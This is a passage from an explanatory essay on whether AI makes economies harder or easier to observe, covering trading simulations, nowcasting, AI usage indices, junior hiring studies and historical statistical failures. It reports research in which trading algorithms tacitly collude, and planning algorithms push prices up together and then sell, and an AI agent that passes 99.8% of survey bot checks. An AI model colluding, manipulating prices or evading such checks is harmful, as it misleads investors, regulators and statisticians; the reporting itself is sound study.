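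When random trading was heavy, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the algorithms still ordered cautiously. If a large order did badly by chance, it received a very low score and the algorithm stopped trying it, so the score never recovered. An order that did well by chance stayed in use until its score settled at a realistic level. Large orders have more volatile results, so the algorithms abandoned them more often. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Either way, prices became less informative and the market became less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

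The commentator Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say there was none. The distinction matters in law because, according to Fortune (2025), regulators have traditionally looked for evidence that people communicated, and these algorithms don't need to communicate. It matters less to someone trying to learn from the price, which reveals less whether or not the behaviour is called collusion.

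The experiment's artificial conditions are a bigger limitation. Dou and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They gave both algorithms the same design and settings, and ran each simulation until neither had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. This took about 20 million to 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, nonstop, that would be about eight months to nearly 1,600 years. Real algorithms can trade much faster and firms can train them in simulations, but real markets change while the algorithms learn.

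More advanced algorithms might mislead people more actively. Itay Goldstein, one of the three researchers, describes later simulations in which algorithms that plan ahead learned to push prices up together and then sell, causing something like a crash. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* links this to strong feedback trading, in which investors buy because prices have risen. If algorithms pushed up the price of tin this way, even manufacturers who never ask why prices change would cut back on a metal that was not scarce.

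### Different AI, different behaviour

How developers build AI traders may affect whether the traders coordinate at all. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. A fund with bad enough assets fails whatever the investors do, and one with good enough assets survives even if everybody withdraws. Between those extremes, each investor's best choice depends on what the others will do.

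Q-learning investors coordinated well, but they withdrew too often when the fund could fail. The European Central Bank's summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), explains that each failure lowered the score for staying invested, while withdrawing always paid a small, certain amount. This resembles the "artificial stupidity" that made trading algorithms too cautious. The ECB points out, however, that the trading algorithms ended up richer, while investors do not benefit in the same way from withdrawing too often.

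Investors run by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, analyzed the structure of the problem better than Q-learning investors did, but their predictions differed from one another, so they coordinated less. An observer would therefore need to know what kind of AI was making the decisions in order to interpret withdrawals. Q-learning investors might withdraw heavily from a sound fund only because their training had included too many failures.

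### The flash crash of May 2010

Even much simpler programs have produced price moves that took people months to explain. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint reconstruction of the events on 30 September, almost five months later.

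The regulators focused on an investment firm that had used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program adjusted its speed to the volume of recent trading and ignored the price. High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency trading firms were rapidly passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume was a bad proxy for demand, and the program sold faster as the market fell.

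The exchange where the futures traded disputed the emphasis on this one seller. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London, with manipulation that had contributed to the crash. He had placed large orders that he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Researchers still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

Investigators needed five months to explain the fall, even though regulators had trading records and legal powers and the programs were far simpler than current AI. Explaining a crash among systems that learn and adapt might take much longer. But prices had recovered long before anybody explained the fall, so the recovery did not depend on an explanation. AI could also make such investigations faster, as Brunnermeier acknowledges.

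### Did anyone ever understand the market?

Many people would reply to Brunnermeier that nobody has ever understood the economy. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a 2022 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Richard Danzig argues that markets have always been opaque and that people mostly accept this. If people could predict markets, he writes, they would not need them. Newspapers offer conflicting explanations of the previous day's share prices, and readers keep investing. People grow comfortable with familiar systems they don't understand, and most users don't care how a system works if it works well.

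Hayek's account strengthens this objection. He admired prices because people could use them without understanding what caused them. If AI traders respond to a flooded mine faster and more accurately than people would, manufacturers will have a better price to act on, even if no human can reconstruct the trades behind it.

But Danzig thinks opacity is a serious problem for overseers, the people responsible for preventing disasters. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, investors relied on top credit ratings for mortgage bonds that were much riskier than the ratings implied. The case for tolerating opacity is much weaker for long-lived investments, because even people who don't need an explanation need some way to judge results. A manufacturer soon learns whether tin is really scarce, but a pension saver may not learn for 30 years whether the price of a bond was sensible.

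The economist Raghuram Rajan, who responded to the paper at Jackson Hole, raised several other objections in his slides, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*. He asked whether the contest would be between people and AI, since people on both sides would have AI. Brunnermeier expects traders to keep an advantage even if central banks use AI, partly because central banks publish their speeches and minutes, which can become training data. This is plausible, but Brunnermeier has no measurements to support it.

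Rajan also asks whether people's behaviour is any easier to explain than machines'. Financial institutions already use capital, collateral and limits on borrowing to protect themselves against behaviour they can't explain. A bank with enough capital can absorb a loss whatever caused it. Researchers may also learn to interpret AI systems better, which would weaken the argument, because asymmetric understanding lasts only while nobody can explain what the AI is doing. AI traders might also calm a market by continuing to buy when people panic.

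Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may be AI systems all doing the same thing. He cites portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors sold automatically as share prices fell, which contributed to the crash of October 1987. Its users understood the rule, but too many of them followed it at once. To see whether AI systems behave alike, Rajan asked three chatbots to write "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, and each produced a different verse. Kim and colleagues' finding that language models often choose the same wrong answers is better evidence, and it suggests that AI systems do behave alike.

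Brunnermeier agrees with much of the optimistic case. He presents his scenario as an extreme one that people should prepare for, and thinks that AI's benefits to finance, such as cheaper advice and better fraud detection, probably outweigh the risks. Simulations support his concern about collusion and his claim that the type of AI matters. His claims that prices will become unreadable and that AI traders could trap central banks into rescuing them are conjecture, partly based on an analogy with Go. He does not show that AI has made prices in any real market less informative, and he lists new tests of market efficiency among the research still to do.

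Central bankers found the paper useful but had more immediate concerns. Reuters reported that much of the conversation at Jackson Hole was about the Treasury's purchases of its own debt and the new communication style of Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chair. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers presenting "stark alternatives" could help people have a robust conversation. But she and other central bankers were focused on nearer-term effects of AI, and Warsh asked in his speech whether it would raise productivity and what it would mean for workers. None of those quoted endorsed Brunnermeier's more drastic proposals, such as making central banks less predictable.

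Officials had seemed more worried about AI in July, at the ECB's annual forum in Portugal. CNA reported that Goldstein told them about the simulated bubbles, and that Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund asked how supervisors could assess lending decisions that AI agents make and nobody can explain. Adrian's question concerns individual loans, so supervisors could start investigating it by checking which borrowers repay.

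## Can AI make the economy easier to observe?

The case that AI makes an economy easier to observe is that more activity will leave detailed records as machines take over factories, warehouses and shops. For example, a bank that lets AI agents approve loans gets a record of every application, decision and repayment, which is much more than human loan officers leave. AI can also read records that used to need a clerk, such as photographs and handwritten invoices, and produce figures in days rather than months. AI companies' logs even include work that statisticians miss, such as a will drafted for $5. The US government shutdown of 2025 showed the advantage of stored records on a small scale, because payroll figures could still be collected from them after household interviews had been missed.

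### What shops, payrolls and satellites record

A program can copy as many prices from retailers' websites in a few hours as the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects in a month. In 2017 the economist Alberto Cavallo compared 56 large retailers in ten countries and found that the online price matched the price in the shop about 72% of the time. Checkout scanners also record how much people bought, which websites don't show. Statistical offices in the Netherlands, Norway and Australia have used supermarkets' scanner records for years.

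Such detailed records can distort a standard price index. Suppose shoppers normally buy ten packs of detergent and ten of rice a week, all at $10. One week detergent drops to $5, and they stock up on 100 packs. The next week it costs $10 again, and they buy only one. One common index weights each price change by the product's average share of spending in the two weeks. The fall in price gets a weight of 67% and the rise 46%, so the index ends 13% lower even though both prices are back where they started. Statisticians call this chain drift and avoid it with formulas that compare many weeks at once.

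Payroll records can come close to a complete count of employees. British employers report to the tax office whenever they pay their staff, but some report late. In June 2025 the Office for National Statistics estimated that the number of employees had fallen by 109,000 in May. A month later it revised the estimate to 25,000. The revision was less than 0.3% of some 30 million employees, but it reduced an alarming fall to a small one.

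Satellite images help most where surveys are rare. In 2020, Christopher Yeh and co-authors published a model that estimated the wealth of African villages from these images. In countries left out of its training, its estimates explained about 70% of the variation in wealth that surveys had measured. The model tracked changes in wealth over time less accurately. Satellite images also show roofs and crops much better than they show software or legal advice.

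Financial supervisors have gained from machine records too. After the flash crash of 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered a single record of every order to buy or sell US shares and options. Firms began reporting to it in 2020. Software can also search records for patterns that people would miss. In 2023 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that analysing several banks' payments together could find up to three times as many money-laundering schemes as applying rules at each bank alone. The test used artificial payments, so the researchers knew which ones were criminal and could count the schemes the software missed. Supervisors can't easily do this with real payments.

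### How nowcasting works

Fast data are usually incomplete and often disagree. Nowcasting combines them to estimate the present state of the economy before official figures appear. It treats growth as a hidden state, which nobody observes directly, and each indicator as a noisy measurement of it. Many nowcasts use a method that Rudolf Kalman published around the time he defined observability. With a single hidden quantity, it works like this:

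1. Start with an estimate of growth and its variance *P*, the square of its typical error.
2. When an indicator arrives, convert it into the growth rate it implies, with its own error variance *R*.
3. Calculate the weight K = P / (P + R).
4. Move the estimate by K × (indicator − estimate), and reduce its variance to (1 − K) × P.
5. Before the next period, increase the variance, because growth may have changed.

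Suppose economists expect growth of 2%, with a typical error of 1 point, so the variance P is 1. Card payments then suggest 3%, with a typical error of half a point, so their variance R is 0.25. The weight on card payments is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the estimate rises to 2.8%, with a variance of 0.2. Next, a survey of factory managers suggests growth of only 1%. The survey is less reliable, with R = 0.8, so its weight is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.2. The estimate falls to 2.44%, with a variance of 0.16 and a typical error of 0.4 points, which is smaller than the error of any of the three sources alone.

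The method assumes that the indicators' errors are independent. If the card-payment data and the survey are wrong for the same reason, the nowcast will look more certain than it should. Agreement among several AI checkers is misleading in the same way if they all miss the same errors.

The method also has to assume how much growth usually changes, so it handles abrupt shocks poorly. Suppose growth typically changes by 0.3 points between quarters, which adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance and brings it to 0.25. The economy then collapses, and card payments correctly show growth of −8%. Their weight is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, so the nowcast moves only halfway, to about −2.8%. Economists could set the method to assume larger changes, but it would then overreact to noise in ordinary quarters. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stopped publishing its nowcast for two years from September 2021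 because the pandemic had made the data so volatile.

### Do newer methods do better?

Machine-learning models can find relationships that a simple formula misses, but some of those relationships stop holding in a crisis. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) compares several kinds of model for Singapore's GDP with a dynamic factor model, a standard method that explains many indicators by a few unobserved factors. Neural networks and models that combine many decision trees often beat the standard method, but they were more vulnerable to shocks, especially during COVID-19. Simpler linear models that limit the influence of each indicator held up better. Afterwards, several of the complex models recovered quickly and kept an advantage over the standard method. An institution might therefore want to run both kinds, since it can't know in advance when a shock will come.

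A language model is hard to test on past quarters because its training data may include the official figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a six-month test by having four AI agents estimate 16 US indicators every hour until each official release. The agents could search the web, but the figures had not been published yet. To compare results across indicators, the study measured how well the gap between an agent's estimate and professional forecasts predicted the movement of share prices when each figure came out. This measure gives more weight to releases that investors care about.

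The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, tied with the consensus of professional forecasters on this score. Zhao and colleagues ran three tests and found no evidence that the agents had copied the professionals' forecasts. In simulated betting, several agents were also competitive with the Federal Reserve's regional banks on GDP and unemployment. Results varied widely between indicators, and six months is too short to show how the agents would handle a crisis. A tie is still a good result, because anyone can get a new estimate from the agents every hour.

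Both studies test nowcasts by how well they predict official figures. An agent that predicted GDP perfectly would still miss everything that GDP misses, including most unpaid work and any AI services hidden by a bad price index. People need new measurements to capture these, because a nowcast only estimates existing figures sooner.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies have records of what people ask AI to do, which no statistical agency has. Anthropic (2026) publishes an Economic Index of how people use its AI model, Claude, and the June edition drew on conversations sampled every day. On 14 April, the day before the US deadline for tax returns, tax questions made up about eight times their average share in May, and they dropped sharply two days later. Some of the people asking were probably doing work that an accountant used to do, and that work showed up in the index's data within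 days.

A similar project, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), sorted about 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 by activity. It found AI use in occupations that account for 88% of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of the job's tasks. In non-routine mental work, fewer than 10% of conversations tried to hand over a whole task. More than 86% of conversations took place outside work. Google's researchers estimate that if AI saved people half an hour a week at home, the unpaid gain could be worth about $100 billion a year in the United States, but they did not measure whether it saves that much time.

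To test their sorting, Iscenko and colleagues had an AI model write conversations for known jobs, then checked whether their system could identify them:

| Level of detail | Number of categories | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Broad job group | 23 | 72% |
| Occupation | 1,016 | 42% |
| Specific task | 18,797 | 23% |

These results are far better than chance, and people also find this kind of classification difficult. In a 1983 study that Google's researchers cite, workers and their employers disagreed about the worker's broad occupation 17% of the time and the detailed occupation 42% of the time. But the same AI model wrote the test conversations and sorted them, which may have made the test too easy. Anthropic's January 2026 report similarly relies on Claude to answer questions about Claude's own transcripts. Such indices are more useful for broad kinds of work than for individual tasks.

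A larger problem is that these datasets leave out some uses of AI. Google's researchers couldn't see the content of requests that paying customers send directly to its models from their own software. A firm would use that route to automate a job from start to finish, so Google's finding that people rarely hand over whole tasks may not apply there. In Anthropic's data, the amount of human involvement varies greatly by product. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation, while the median session in Claude Code, a tool designed for delegating work, took one human prompt. Anthropic has also reported more automation than Google, according to Axios (2026).

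### A payroll study and its rival

Usage data show what people do with AI, but governments mostly want to know how it affects jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied this using records from ADP, a payroll company, for a sample of 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. They found no widespread loss of jobs to AI through June 2026, but young workers in some occupations had fallen behind.

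Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. In the other three-fifths, it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap. The 16% figure that Catalini and colleagues cite comes from an earlier version of the study, which adjusted for shocks at each firm.

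The main official survey of households reaches too few young workers in each occupation to show such a pattern clearly. Payroll records also show that the pattern arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them rather than to help them. This fits the idea that AI is replacing beginners, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap.

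Remote work is a plausible alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners need supervision and learn partly by watching colleagues, and both are harder when people work from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In separate analyses, a two-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires going to junior workers by 2025. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

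Brynjolfsson and colleagues then added remote work to their own analysis, along with other possible causes. They compared young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth:

| Adjusted for | Relative change since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points |
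| All three | −8 points (no longer clearly different from zero) |

Remote work makes little difference to the gap, which also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Education matters more, but the result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic damaged students' learning, education is a rival explanation to AI. But adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect if AI is best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

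The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also inconclusive. Deming (2026) points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI-exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were only back to their earlier position by November 2022. A return to normal would have stopped there, but the decline continued for more than three years. In a study described by Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work, but he found no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

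### Why faster data did not settle the cause

Economists disagree about this case partly because AI and remote work affect the same people. Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 between exposure to AI and exposure to remote work. If this is treated as an ordinary correlation, the two share about 59% of their variation (0.77²). Software developers are near the top of both rankings and janitors are near the bottom, so another month of data on these jobs does little to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

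Economists could learn more about the separate effects of AI and remote work from cases where only one is present, such as a firm that uses AI heavily but keeps everyone in the office. Lambert and Schindler made some progress by looking at actual remote work. They found that firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior workers than similar ones that didn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not compare firms by their AI use, because ADP removes firms' identities from the data. They compared states instead, and found that employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell most where people use Claude most. This is a weak substitute because states differ in many other ways. Neither group rules out the other's explanation, and both AI and remote work may have contributed.

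The size of the gap is uncertain too. Between 2022 and 2024, employment in the most exposed occupations fell relative to the least exposed by about 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the Census Bureau's recent changes to its population estimates may have distorted the comparison. ADP's sample also has few very small firms, so some of the jobs that disappeared from it may have moved to employers it doesn't cover.

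### Why estimates still need surveys

The comparison with the American Community Survey was possible because people still answered it. Ground truth, a trusted direct measurement for checking estimates, is getting harder to obtain. The response rate for the US household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate fell from about 90% in 2013 to below 70% in 2025. The rate for Britain's equivalent survey dropped to about 17% in 2023, and the Office for National Statistics temporarily stopped publishing the results.

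A low response rate biases a survey when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Suppose 70% of people answer, and unemployment is 5% among them and 8% among everyone else. True unemployment is 5.9%, but the survey shows 5%. Statisticians can correct for known differences, such as age, but not for differences they can't observe. A nowcast trained to predict the survey result would learn to predict 5%, so it would understate unemployment even if it predicted the survey very accurately.

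Statisticians can sometimes check a survey against other records. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its survey of employers with tax records and initially estimated that the survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs, or 0.6%. No equivalent record shows which people want a job but have given up looking.

Some researchers have asked language models to answer surveys in place of people. In 2024 James Bisbee and co-authors reported that ChatGPT, asked to answer as various Americans, gave averages close to those of a real survey. But its answers varied less than real people's, and the same questions produced different results a few months later. Joon Sung Park and co-authors did better by interviewing 1,052 people for two hours each and giving a model the transcripts. The model predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants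 reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This might make interviews more useful, but someone still has to conduct them, and a model built on last year's interviews won't show that a family lost its income last week.

AI can also contaminate real surveys. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks he gave it. Online surveys use these checks to catch careless people and bots. Official surveys that contact people at known addresses are less exposed to this problem than polls that pay anyone who signs up.

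### Who owns the records, and who changes them

Private firms own many of the new records and can withdraw them. According to press reports in October 2025, ADP stopped giving the Federal Reserve anonymized weekly payroll data soon after a Fed governor mentioned the data in a speech. The Stanford researchers can't publish the individual records behind their study, so outsiders can't fully check it, though the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* gives updated results. A statistics law could require firms to supply such data. Many countries already require firms to answer business surveys.

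Firms also change their products without considering the effect on statistics that rely on them. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated the spread of flu from people's searches. In the winter of 2012–13, its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was about twice the official figure. Researchers later suggested that news coverage had prompted healthy people to search for flu, and that Google's changes to its search engine had altered what people searched for. Researchers could detect the error because doctors were still reporting actual cases.

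AI agents could make economic indicators unreliable more quickly. Job advertisements used to be a reasonable guide to hiring because writing one took some effort. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles and John Horton suggesting that AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive statisticians. If lenders or central banks began to rely on an indicator, Goodhart's law would add to the problem, because agents could easily move it.

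### Could computers replace the market?

The most ambitious version of the optimistic case is that computers could observe an economy well enough to run it. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that socialist planners could find the right prices by trial and error. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations for those prices in less than a second. He called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He conceded that some economies might be too complex for the computers of the time, but thought computers had an advantage in planning long-term investment, for which current prices are a poor guide.

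One objection to planning an economy by computer is that the calculation is too large. In 2012 the statistician Cosma Shalizi considered a plan for about 12 million products, a common estimate of the number in the Soviet economy, and supposed that a computer could solve it in one second. If planners also distinguished a thousand combinations of place and date, the problem would be a thousand times larger. With standard methods, computing time grows roughly as the 3.5th power of the problem's size, so the plan would take 1,000^3.5 seconds, or about a thousand years. Faster computers and approximate answers weaken this objection. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since the 1990s that planners need only a good approximation, which is much easier to compute because most products use few others as inputs.

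A second reply, which follows from Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, does not depend on computing power. Many of the numbers a planner has to put into the equations don't exist until people choose. A shop's records might show that a family bought two kilos of coffee at $10, but they can't show how much the family would have bought at $20. A planner would need that number only if coffee became scarce. People might also lie if the plan depended on their answers.

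AI narrows this gap but does not close it. Erik Brynjolfsson and the economist Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can use, which would favour larger firms and more centralised decisions. Shops can use AI to vary their prices and learn how customers respond. But they learn this by selling things, so the planner would still need something like a market to produce the data. People can reject Lange's conclusion and still think better records will help them see what an economy is doing.

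### Making firms report

Governments could fill some of the gaps by requiring employers to report where they use AI and whether it has led to job cuts. Few have done so yet. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation or other new technology contributed. According to press reports in early 2026, none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices reported that it had. AI may not have caused any of those layoffs, but companies also have little to gain by saying that it did.

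In November 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, that would go further. Large companies and federal agencies would report every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many jobs they had left unfilled for the same reason. The Department of Labor would publish the totals. Congress has not passed the bill. The European Union's AI Act will require employers to tell workers before using certain high-risk AI systems at work, and will require developers to register most of these systems in a database. Those duties are not yet in force, and they would not produce figures on jobs.

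Layoff notices would have missed the pattern that the payroll study found, because employers don't file them when they simply stop hiring beginners. The Senate bill does cover unfilled jobs, but employers would have to say why they didn't hire somebody, and economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about the reasons. Employers could more reliably report facts they already know, such as which tasks they gave to AI agents and when. Economists could then compare employment at those firms before and after the change, and with employment at similar firms that had not used agents.

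## Have economies failed while their figures looked good?

Compulsory reports help only if the people filing them have no strong reason to mislead. In China in 1958, officials could win promotion by reporting huge harvests and lose their posts by urging caution, and millions of people starved after years of record figures. Good figures also hid growing problems, in different ways, in the Soviet economy, the Newfoundland cod fishery and the market for American mortgage securities. No highly automated economy exists to study, so failures like these are the closest evidence of how a disaster can build up behind good figures. All four cases are famous because someone eventually discovered the problem, so they can't show how common such failures are.

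### China's grain reports, 1958 to 1961

During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to rapidly industrialize China, local officials competed to report record yields. By September 1958, the record claimed for rice was equivalent to 453 tonnes per hectare, according to figures in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). Chinese rice farms now average about 7 tonnes per hectare. That November, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture estimated the national grain harvest at 425 million tonnes and guaranteed at least 375 million, but the actual harvest was about 200 million.

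The vice-premier had already lowered the reported figures to allow for exaggeration. No single discount would have corrected them all, because Shandong Province had overstated its harvest by 308% and Jilin by only 13%. Halving every figure would have put Shandong's harvest at twice its real size and Jilin's at little more than half.

In August 1959 the Chinese government cut its published figure for the 1958 grain harvest to 250 million tonnes, which was still too high, and it later claimed 270 million for 1959. The real harvest fell by 15% in 1959, to about 170 million tonnes, and by at least as much again in 1960. China's leaders believed they had a surplus, so in 1959 they cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013), a review of a collection of party documents, reports that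 the state took 39.7% of the 1959 crop. In 1960 planners called for at least one pig per person. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China* (Jones and Poleman, 1962) recounts that the piglets soon died in huge numbers, mostly because there was no grain to feed them.

Fan and colleagues estimate that about 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Most estimates for the whole famine range from 16 to 30 million deaths, though some reach 45 million. The false harvest figures also made the famine worse by encouraging the government to move resources from farming to industry and to collect too much grain. Li and Yang (2005) attribute 61% of the fall in output to these two policies.

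The villagers knew they were starving, and provincial officials evidently knew too. Fan and colleagues show this by comparing how much grain provincial officials chose to sell back to villages with how much Beijing chose to move between provinces. In 1959 and 1960, provinces with worse famine sold more grain back to their villages, but Beijing did not take less from those provinces until 1961. It had taken less from provinces with poor harvests in 1954 and 1956, so the system was able to respond to bad harvests. The head of the national statistics bureau had even advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and keep the true figures for themselves.

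Historians disagree about how much Mao knew. Fan and colleagues conclude that Beijing was largely unaware of the famine until late 1960, but their comparison shows only that Beijing did not act, which could also be because its leaders knew and refused to. In April 1958 the party's central office had circulated reports of food shortages and starvation in 16 provinces and regions. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) argues that Mao recognized in late 1958 that his policies were starving people, then revived them in 1959 and deliberately ignored what he had learned. Zhou's *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence* (2016) also concludes from the archives that people deliberately ignored the failure. Ignorance and deliberate neglect may each be part of the explanation. Mao purged his defence minister for criticizing the Leap in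 1959, after which few officials would have dared to tell him that the hunger was getting worse. Local officials also intercepted letters to him, and some villagers walked to other counties to post theirs.

In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture where about a million people had died of hunger and violence. He sent colleagues to investigate and asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Party staff went to the countryside that autumn with orders to weigh the harvest honestly. Relief began in early 1961, about two years after the famine had spread across the country.

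Foreign observers took much longer to understand the scale of the famine. Jones and Poleman rightly rejected the official harvest figures, but their own estimate for 1960 was 185 million tonnes, at least 40 million too high. They also assumed that the population was still growing by 2.4% a year, so their figures could not reflect a famine that killed millions. *Risk of Hyperglycemia and Diabetes after Early-Life Famine Exposure*, a medical study of the survivors, reports that Western researchers recognized the scale only after China released census data in the 1980s.

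### Soviet growth, 1928 to 1985

According to official Soviet statistics, national income grew about 90-fold between 1928 and 1985. In February 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigorii Khanin argued in the magazine *Novy Mir* that it had grown only six- or sevenfold. Over those 57 years, the official figure implies growth of 8.2% a year, and their estimate a little over 3%.

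Much of the difference was hidden inflation. Soviet factories had output targets in roubles, and the easiest way to meet one was often to introduce a barely changed model at a higher price. Suppose a factory replaces a 100-rouble lamp with an almost identical one at 120 roubles. If statisticians accept that the new lamp is 20% better, they record 20% more output from the same number of lamps. Some managers also reported goods they had never made.

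Khanin worked largely from physical quantities, avoiding the rouble figures where he could. An interview in The Russian Reader's *Russia's Economic Performance* explains that these quantities were fairly reliable because planners needed them to run the economy. False steel figures, for example, would soon have left factories idle. According to HSE University in Moscow, the figures for coal and oil are better than those for more complex goods, since coal changed much less than machine tools between 1930 and 1980.

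Later assessments broadly support Khanin's view that the official growth rates were far too high. Khanin estimated that growth averaged 3.8% a year from 1950 to 1987, the same as the CIA's estimate. The match is partly luck, because the CIA counted services that Khanin left out, and Khanin found faster growth than the CIA did in the 1950s and much slower growth later. For 1981 to 1985, he estimated 0.6% a year, compared with the CIA's figure of about 2% and the official figure of more than 3%. In *Whether soviet economy needs to be protected by the crafty figures?*, Khanin defends his estimates and argues that the CIA's method exaggerated growth. Other economists complained that he had not described his methods fully enough for anyone to repeat them.

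Many people had already known that something was wrong. Western economists had disputed the official figures since the 1930s, factory managers knew when their own reports were false, and shoppers saw the shortages. Khanin had published alternative estimates for industrial enterprises in an academic journal in 1981. But the wider Soviet public could read the argument only once Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship, nearly 60 years after the start of the period that Khanin and Selyunin reassessed.

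The official figures did show growth slowing, from about 10% a year in the 1950s to between 3% and 4% in the early 1980s. So they misled people more about how close the economy had come to a standstill than about its direction.

### Newfoundland's cod before 1992

In the 1980s, trawlers off Newfoundland caught plenty of cod per hour of fishing. Government scientists used this catch rate, along with surveys by research ships, to estimate how many cod were left. But the stock was collapsing, and by 1992 the mass of cod old enough to breed was about 1% of what it had been in the early 1960s. Overfishing was the main cause, though scientists still argue about how much unusually cold water contributed.

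A catch rate can stay high as a stock shrinks, because boats go where the fish are. Suppose cod live on ten fishing grounds, and the survivors of a 90% decline all gather on one. Boats that find that ground will catch as many fish per hour as before. Rose and Kulka, in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries*, found something close to this in the Bonavista corridor. Between 1990 and 1993, the catch rate tracked the density of fish where the boats were working, but not the size of the whole stock. The densely populated areas shrank as the cod declined, and the fleet crowded into them.

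Fisheries scientists describe the relation between the catch rate and the stock as

catch rate = q × N^β

where N is the size of the stock and q, called catchability, depends on the boats and their equipment. If β is 1, the catch rate falls in proportion to the stock. If β is 0.3 and the stock falls by 90%, the new catch rate is 0.1^0.3 ≈ 0.5 of the old one, so it falls by only half.

| β | Fall in the catch rate when the stock falls 90% |
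|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 82% |
| 0.64 | 77% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0 | None |

In 2001 Harley, Myers and Dunn compared 297 series of catch rates with independent research surveys. Their average estimates of β for cod, flatfish and related groups were between 0.64 and 0.75, so a typical catch rate exaggerates the health of a stock but doesn't hide a collapse. A β of 0.3 is unusually low. For a time, the catch rate for northern cod even rose as the stock fell. With a positive β, that can happen only if q rises, as it can when boats and fish-finding equipment improve.

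A decline is easiest to miss early on. With a β of 0.3, losing 30% of the stock lowers the catch rate by about 10%, which a fleet might blame on bad weather.

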